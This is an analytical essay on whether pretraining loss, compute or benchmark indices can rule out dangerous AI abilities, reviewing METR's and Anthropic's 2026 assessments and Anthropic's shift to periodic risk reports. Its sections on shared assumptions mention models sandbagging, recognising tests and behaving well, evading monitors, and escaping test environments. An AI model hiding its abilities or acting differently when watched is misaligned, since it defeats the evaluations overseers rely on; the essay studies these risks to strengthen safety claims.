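Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputed the first step on 4 December 2026 in his reply to Pachocki, who had proposed common limits on loss. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything added at that later stage. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 机器之心 reports his figures. The table's last column gives the public scores from Epoch AI, with confidence intervals.

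| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
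| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

Each company measured loss on its own text, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models follow the same pattern over a smaller range. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with these results, although its index and Anthropic's may share much of their data. Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-4o and o1 do not overlap, nor do those for GPT-4.5 and o3.

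The comparison is not quite a fair test of loss, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length but did not train GPT-4.5 that way. With that training, GPT-4.5 might have beaten both. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, learns to access it in later training, and can apply it with the help of the software around the model. He finds that loss still tracks models' perceived performance surprisingly well. On this view, loss measures what a model could do given suitable later training and software.

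That isn't enough to support the safety claim, which covers whatever people can get out of the model during a stated period. A developer who relies on loss would have to work out how capable the best later training could make a base model (a model straight after pretraining), and the record suggests the gains could be large. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. Loss may have improved more than it appears to have, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. But GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all came with or after that change, so it can't explain the differences among them.

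Loss tracks the index score better when models have had similar later training. 机器之心 gives the loss and index score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.225 for the newest internal model, while the index score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. The two measures rank the models in the same order, except that an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower on the index. Some of this agreement would appear anyway, because both measures improve with time.

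### How much ability grows at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to separate the effect of loss from the effect of time. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and measured each base model's loss on text written after its training data ended. He then fitted the formula

index score = a − b × (loss) + c × (release date)

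The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The last term is the one that matters for a limit, because it shows how much models improve each year at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

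At 6.9 points a year, a safety claim that lasts six months uses up about 3.5 points of margin, which a developer could plan for. But Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with their invention. In the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, the index score rose by 22 points at almost the same loss. The 6.9-point rate describes steady improvement within one way of training models and doesn't predict how much the next way will add. Ivanov also doubts whether the trend would hold for closed models, particularly if a cap on loss left later training as the main way to improve them.

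Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov checked this and got nearly the same result with code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. Results were less consistent across the individual datasets within each mixture, so the check gives more support for using loss to measure general ability than for using it to measure ability in one subject.

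Improvements in loss and in ability have also sped up at different times. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published for its base models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. It also reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point.

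The indexes had sped up earlier. According to Epoch AI, in April 2024 the best score began to grow almost twice as fast, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The blogger nostalgebraist traces that change to OpenAI's models alone and finds a similar one for Anthropic's models only in late 2025 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*).

One possible explanation from METR's researchers, summarised by Techkoll, is that models differ in how well they use a long output, for example by reasoning through a problem before they answer. Getting better at this would raise benchmark scores but hardly affect loss, which depends on predicting one token at a time. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. Another possibility is that the models of 2026 gained abilities that the benchmarks do not test, which would support Pachocki's case for watching loss.

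Either way, the relationship between loss and ability is not fixed. A loss limit based on the relationship in early 2024 would have been too lax by 2025, because models gained ability without any fall in loss. In 2026, the error seems to be in the safer direction.

### Kaplan on training compute

Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to ability than loss, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it set no limit on the pace of its own research. California's law and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold, which Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering to 10²⁵. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement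 learning, but the size of a single run no longer reflects how much they use.

A large run can also produce an unremarkable model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. For a safety claim, flagging an unremarkable model matters less than missing a frontier model that falls below the threshold.

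### Equal scores, different strengths

A combined benchmark score avoids most of these problems because evaluators measure it on the finished model. It leaves open whether a model with a low overall score could be strong in the one subject needed to cause a particular harm.

Models with similar overall scores can differ by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics. If some harm required mathematical ability of 168, a developer who looked only at Astra's overall score of 166 would wrongly conclude that the model fell short.

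In a different test, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did badly at software engineering, although it came first overall. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology and cybersecurity. The results for single fields are rough because each field had only about 19 tasks on average.

The largest difference comes from Hong's November 2026 comparison of models on Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have about the same index score, but when graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 82 percent. This large gap appeared on tasks that resemble real jobs more than most benchmarks do. Attackers' tasks also resemble real jobs, in that the instructions are unclear and nobody scores the results.

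An ability can also improve at a different rate from the general trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. By the same reasoning, an ability that developers train intensively can presumably improve faster than the general trend.

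All of these results compare strong models with one another. They show that models with equal scores can have different abilities, but not that a model 40 points behind the frontier could match it in one subject. They also give no reason to think that GPT-2 might be good at hacking.

Researchers already use general measures to predict particular results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of forecasting how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. Some predicted performance directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as the single number that best accounts for differences in models' scores across benchmarks. These forecasts describe the typical model at a given level. A safety claim also has to hold for a model that is unusually good at something dangerous, and a method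 that forecasts averages well can miss every such model.

### Narrow specialist models

Specialist models are the clearest exceptions, because some are strong in a dangerous field and have almost no general ability. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) made a drug-discovery program favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The program could not have processed the questions in any of the benchmarks behind the index.

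A larger example from biology is Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters that the Arc Institute and its partners introduced in 2025. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation. That is less than a quarter of the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but more than 20 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order. As a precaution against misuse, the developers left out of the training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They did this because of the subject, and no measure of general ability would have prompted it.

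A defender of the upper limit can reply that these programs carry out only one step of a harm, and that choosing among the candidates, making the substance and delivering it take general competence that specialist models lack. This is a good reply for a specialist model used alone, but a skilled person can supply the missing competence, and so can a general model that runs the specialist as a tool. A general model's index score doesn't depend on which of these tools it can use, so a developer who relies on the score would also have to show that no available tool supplies what the model lacks.

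### Why a low average does not prove absence

The index has a further problem even for general models. Its formula predicts a success rate that falls gradually as a model's ability drops below a benchmark's difficulty, but never reaches zero.

Take the invented Model A, which has an ability of 3 and faces a benchmark with a difficulty of 4. The formula predicts a score of about 12 percent, which looks like failure. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt has a 12 percent chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

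1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰ ≈ 92 percent

A score of 12 percent could also mean that the model always solves 12 percent of the tasks and never solves the others. Repeating a failed task would then be useless, so an attacker with a single target that the model can't handle would gain nothing by trying again. But an attacker who doesn't care which hospital to break into can try 20 different ones. If the model can handle a random 12 percent of hospitals, the chance that it can handle at least one of the 20 is again 92 percent.

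The next table uses the same invented scale to show how far below a task's difficulty a model must be before it is unlikely to succeed even once in 20 attempts.

| Distance below the benchmark's difficulty | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Almost certain |
| 1 | 12% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Even at a distance of 4, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has more than a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once. The bottom rows also depend on the shape of the curve, because no benchmark is large enough to measure a success rate of 0.03 percent. The real rate could be zero if the model entirely lacks something the task requires, or much higher if the model's ability is uneven.

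### Do wide margins and several limits solve the problem?

People who defend general measures mostly accept that a model's abilities vary around its overall score, and propose a wide safety margin to allow for this, which can work. Suppose that a model's abilities in different subjects are normally distributed around its overall score, with a standard deviation of 4 index points. If the developer keeps the overall score 10 points below the danger level, a given subject has about a 0.6 percent chance of being above it. With 50 independent subjects that could each lead to harm, the chance that at least one is above it rises to 27 percent. A margin of 20 points reduces that chance to roughly one in 70,000.

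The 4-point figure is invented, though it is in line with Lee's results, where single-subject scores differ from the overall score by 2 to 4 points. The bell curve is more doubtful because it describes accidental variation among broadly trained models, so it doesn't cover a model that a developer has deliberately trained heavily on virology.

The margin has to cover other errors too. Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch AI's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's version, perhaps partly because Anthropic tests Claude models in its best internal set-ups. A 10-point margin would not quite cover that difference. A developer also has to allow for better scaffolds and further training during the period the claim covers. Once the margin is wide enough for all of this, the argument is fairly convincing for models far behind the frontier, but it can't rule out the dangerous ability in the newest ones.

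The other common defence is that loss need only be one limit among several. Pachocki's proposal already mentions "other measurements", and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support it on those terms in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They consider a limit on loss better than nothing but worse than some alternatives. They think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would not prevent one of the abilities that developers most want to keep under control.

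Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a limit, companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them in large pretraining runs. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, ability could rise very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in pretraining algorithms as well. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives more time and an imperfect standard can be amended.

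Kaplan is less favourable to a cap on loss. Developers could evade a cap by making a model look weaker than it is, and he argues that doing so would hurt their business less with loss than with an index of finished models, because customers do not pay for low loss. He also expects a cap on loss to push companies towards small base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. One badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments.

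Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together. The misbehaviour score, where lower is better, fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being in a test and might have behaved well for that reason. He concedes that stronger base models can do more without writing down their reasoning, but expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

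Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but developers would also track the finished model's index score, its success at evading monitors in tests designed for that purpose, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. Independent evaluators with employee-level access would test unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Evading monitors is a particular dangerous ability, and somebody had to name it and design a task to test it. Kaplan's alternative therefore loses the main attraction of a general measure, which was that nobody would need to list dangerous abilities.

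## Can several partial kinds of coverage be added together?

Kaplan wants developers to watch several measures at once, and most published safety assessments already mix kinds of evidence. A developer might show that a model fails a necessary step in each known route to a harm, rarely succeeds on a random sample of tasks, and has modest general ability, and that experts found nothing dangerous in a long search. None of these alone can replace a complete list of abilities. How close the combination comes to replacing one depends on whether they would all fail at the same time.

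### Why the combination might be stronger

The company that wants to rule out hospital break-ins by untrained users could make all four arguments. Its list of routes might omit some trick with the hospital's telephone system, but a random sample of users' attempts could include it even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. The sample can miss what a determined attacker would look for, so the company also hires professional hackers to look for it. The hackers may not think of every attack, but a low enough general score would suggest that the model can't carry out the ones they missed. A low average can hide the model's strength in one subject, but if the break-in depends on that subject, the tests of known routes should reveal that strength.

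Having several arguments protects the company against an error in one of them only if each would support the whole claim by itself. If one argument covers attacks on software and another covers attacks by telephone, the company needs both to be right, and each further argument it needs raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Safety reports often combine arguments in both ways, and a long list of evidence looks equally reassuring in either case.

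### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose the company has three arguments, each sufficient on its own and each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that half of each argument's risk comes from a single shared cause, such as a model that hid its ability throughout the testing. The shared cause has a probability c of 5 percent and defeats all three arguments at once. When it is absent, each argument can still fail for its own reasons, with probability q. Each argument's total risk has to stay at 10 percent, so 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, and q is about 5.3 percent. The chance that all three are wrong is then

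c + (1 − c)q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5 percent

That is fifty times the figure for independent arguments. The table also gives the result when the company needs all three arguments to be right.

| How the arguments fail | Claim fails if any one argument would be enough | Claim fails if all three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 27% |
| Half of each one's risk is shared | 5% | 19% |
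| All of the risk is shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared causes hurt a set of back-up arguments but slightly help a chain of necessary ones, because the failures bunch together.

A fourth argument of the same kind would lower the 5 percent chance that all the arguments are wrong by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the company instead found evidence that cut the probability of a shared cause of error from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that all three arguments were wrong would fall to about 1 percent. Once a developer has two or three arguments, it usually gains more from checking what they have in common than from adding another.

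Several failed tests are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tests can miss it for the same reason. If each test misses the ability one time in five and the misses are independent, three failures divide the odds that the model has the ability by 125. If half of the misses come from a shared cause, three failures divide the odds by only about ten. Starting from 20 percent, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 0.2 percent in the first case and 2.5 percent in the second.

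Nobody knows the value of c for any AI model. Butler and Finelli had the same problem with programs that vote. An evaluator who multiplies the small probabilities is assuming that c is zero.

### What the four kinds have in common

The most important shared assumption is that the model showed its real ability. Tests of known routes, random samples, combined benchmark scores and expert searches all measure what a model does, so sandbagging could make all of them understate its ability. Evaluators could also cause this by mistake, for example by using the same weak scaffold in every test.

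Training compute and pretraining loss are poor guides to specific abilities, but they do not depend on how the model behaves in tests. Even a weak argument can add a lot if it fails for different reasons than the others. If the company has two arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and half of that risk is shared, the chance that both are wrong is 5.3 percent. Adding a third argument of the same type lowers the chance that all are wrong to 5.0 percent. Adding instead an argument that is wrong 20 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 1.1 percent.

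A limit on compute or loss is not fully independent either, because evaluators have to find the danger level by testing older models, which may also have held back or been tested with poor scaffolds. Such a limit also does not help with a frontier model, whose general ability is high by definition.

The four kinds of coverage also share assumptions about the conditions of use. If someone steals the weights, or the model escapes its test environment, every argument that assumed otherwise fails at once. The same people often produce the evidence for all four kinds. When one company's staff choose the routes, tasks, scaffolds and pass marks, a blind spot in that group can affect all the evidence.

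Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report explicitly combines four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two reasons, "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four. Combining them this way is reasonable if the reasons would fail independently. But a model that recognises tests could behave well in the assessment, and if its predecessors did the same, the experience with them is less reassuring too. Anthropic lists unnoticed test recognition among the limitations of the whole argument.

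### METR's assessments of new Claude models

A good way to analyze a published assessment is to ask which evidence is necessary for its conclusion. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a bound without more hard tasks.

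METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, pursue the wrong measures of success. It also thought the model was roughly on the existing trend, which a small amount of information from Anthropic supported. METR therefore based its conclusion mainly on the model's general ability, not on the tasks it had chosen for the purpose. Mythos 5 had improved on its predecessors by about as much as people expected, and those predecessors could not automate such projects.

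METR (2026) said its primary evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 was background knowledge of trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used its own tests to complement this evidence. One test was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

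That speedrun provided stronger evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2. Based on the result and information from Anthropic, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. A success can establish this kind of improvement. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but expressed uncertainty about this.

Anthropic cites METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own, but the two sets of findings are only partly independent. METR reasoned mainly from evidence that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text. An error in the 212 scores would have misled both organisations. METR's questions to staff and its own runs still provide some independent check, because METR could have noticed a result that did not fit.

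The two organisations do not always address the same question either. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic said that outside testing was "consistent with" its decision about the threshold. This is compatible with METR's warning, but consistency is weak support for the decision.

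### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much more direct access to the evidence in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and took no payment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

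The question was whether AI was speeding up AI research. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

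Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

The study's main estimate relies on a combined benchmark score, which is better suited to measuring the rate of improvement than to setting an upper limit on an ability. A constant error in the scale would largely cancel out when calculating how fast the score was rising, but an error that changed over time, such as one caused by increasing attention to benchmarks, would still affect the estimate.

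The result bears directly on a safety threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI has "dramatically" accelerated research when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from her reading of it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

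Two companies could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have brought the rate to about 1.7. A company that requires AI by itself to double the pace would say that the threshold has not been reached. A company that requires the pace to double, with AI as a plausible main cause, would say that it has effectively been reached at 1.9, given the width of the interval.

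Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing, but much of the redacted material had several plausible readings even for people who had seen it. The study is far more independent than the ten-day assessments because METR could examine Anthropic's records itself, but readers have to trust how METR weighed them.

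### Anthropic's biological judgment on Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities.

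The argument relies on comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly across the biological and chemical evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 can therefore be no more reliable than the judgment about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains at length.

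Anthropic ran two automated tests relevant to developing new weapons, both using unpublished biological data. In one, models designed and evaluated RNA sequences, as 57 human specialists had also done. Anthropic regards this skill as necessary but not sufficient for developing new weapons, so failure would have ruled out this route to them. Mythos 5.1 matched the best specialists, so the test did not rule it out. The model also passed the second test.

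Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1's help and rated it from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. They found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, accepted weak framings of a problem, sometimes misreported the literature, and stated guesses with unjustified precision. People who knew the field caught its errors, while others carried them into their own work.

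Some of the evidence pointed the other way. In a defensive exercise, five teams with AI assistance had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams without a specialist did nearly as well as teams with one, and the best team without one beat a team that had one on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

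So the judgment depends on a known route and a search by experts. Both would mislead if the experts failed to bring out the model's best work, and Anthropic acknowledges that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help from a model. The experts also used a version without safety training, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced than in the released model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, and says that better prompting and software reduced some of them but not the gaps in ideas and knowledge. This is decent evidence that the model was below the threshold, though it doesn't measure how far below.

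The table sorts these conclusions by the evidence that carries them.

| Conclusion | Kind of coverage that carries it | Main shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR: Mythos 5 likely cannot automate research projects of several weeks | General ability, through the trend | Assumes no sudden jump |
| METR: Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step up on checkable tasks | Success on chosen tasks, with information from Anthropic | Few; success is easier to show than inability |
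| METR: Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | General ability, measured over time | Benchmarks may not reflect real work |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 | Known route, plus experts' search | Experts may not have elicited the model's best |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 | Comparison with Mythos 5.1 | Inherits every error in the earlier judgment |

Random sampling carries none of the conclusions that a dangerous ability is absent.

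### Do company reports now support their conclusions?

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims. OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it still concluded that the model fell short of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind did not state what result would change its conclusion. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but this did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. He also thought companies did too little to draw out their models' full abilities. Google DeepMind's score on one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

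Anthropic's explanations, at least, have improved, and a reader can now tell where to disagree with them. The card for Mythos 5.1 gives a pass mark for most of the automated biology tests, identifies which tests can no longer rule anything out, and lists the weaknesses that decided the matter. It also discloses that recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of the AI research tests, so Anthropic stopped running them and relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model.

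An argument can be clearly explained and still be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that put the risk from automated research at "very low", and found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had automated any important field.

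Outside reviewers with access can catch such faults, but readers still cannot see much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relies substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey data. Stein-Perlman's complaint about Sonnet 4 also partly applies to Opus 5.5. Anthropic has now properly explained why it considers the comparison model below the threshold, but it has not said how much better the model's ideas or judgment would have to become to cross it.

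### From fixed thresholds to periodic risk reports

The policy Anthropic adopted in 2023 required the company to have stronger safeguards in place or pause if tests showed that a model had crossed a defined level of ability. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was a "zone of ambiguity", in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could tell whether they had passed it. Its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act, and the third was that one company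 could not meet the strictest safeguards alone.

Partial coverage leads to this ambiguity because a rule such as "if the model crosses this line, stop" requires evidence of which side of the line the model is on, while several partial arguments usually produce only a degree of confidence. Version 3.0 keeps some thresholds but also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that considers abilities, threat models and safeguards together and estimates the overall risk. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

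The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a line, since the finding could be very expensive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists this among Anthropic's justifications for the change. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they think makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer study. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an earlier escape clause had already made the commitment conditional. They prefer an honest account of constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the reports for covering some models used only inside the company.

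The remaining worry about periodic reports is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A fixed threshold made a bad result awkward to reinterpret, but someone weighing many kinds of evidence can always give less weight to the inconvenient kind. Periodic reports suit the evidence better than fixed thresholds do, but they need stronger outside review to be as hard to skew.

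### Safety margins and expiry dates

A developer can also make a combined claim easier to defend by claiming less, for example by treating the model as more dangerous than the evidence shows. Anthropic treats recent models as having CB-1 abilities without having established that they do, and applies the corresponding safeguards. It also gave Mythos 5.1 some protections beyond those, although it judged the model to be below CB-2. If that judgment is wrong, the extra safeguards may still prevent harm. A misleading test does not by itself weaken a filter or an access control, so the safeguards fail for partly different reasons than the tests do. But the developer is then making a claim about safeguards, which needs its own evidence.

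An expiry date limits the claim to a set period, and the same evidence supports a claim about a shorter period with more confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a year without a failure has a 50 percent chance of getting through the next year without one, but an 80 percent chance for the next three months and 92 percent for the next month.

The date should depend on the margin. Suppose a model scores m points below the danger level on some scale, the measurement could be off by e points, and better scaffolds and training add v points a year. The claim should expire after at most

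T = (m − e) / v

With a margin of 10 points, an error of 4 and an improvement of 8 points a year (invented numbers), the claim holds for nine months. If improvement is twice as fast, it holds for four and a half. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast concerns new models, not better ways of using old ones. But if AI is speeding up research in general, developers should presumably set earlier expiry dates for their claims about existing models too.

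Anthropic's reports already have something like an expiry date. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July, and the next report is due within six months of that one. In between, each system card describes how a new model changes the assessment. These updates can become a series of small comparisons in which nobody repeats the original search. An expiry date is more useful if renewing the assessment requires new evidence, especially about the assumptions that all the arguments share. For instance, evaluators could run the best new scaffold on the old model, or plant abilities again to see whether their methods still find them.

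Some events should end a claim early, such as theft of the weights, a new elicitation method or an incident that contradicts the threat model. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 shows how quickly such a document can become outdated. It recorded observations from 23 September but appeared on 9 November, by which time METR was directing readers to its longer study for a broader understanding of research automation at Anthropic.

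A margin can absorb a hidden shared error if the error is small, and a review date limits how long people rely on the error before someone has to re-evaluate the model, but neither makes the error less likely. Both also depend on the developer still being able to add safeguards or withdraw the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.
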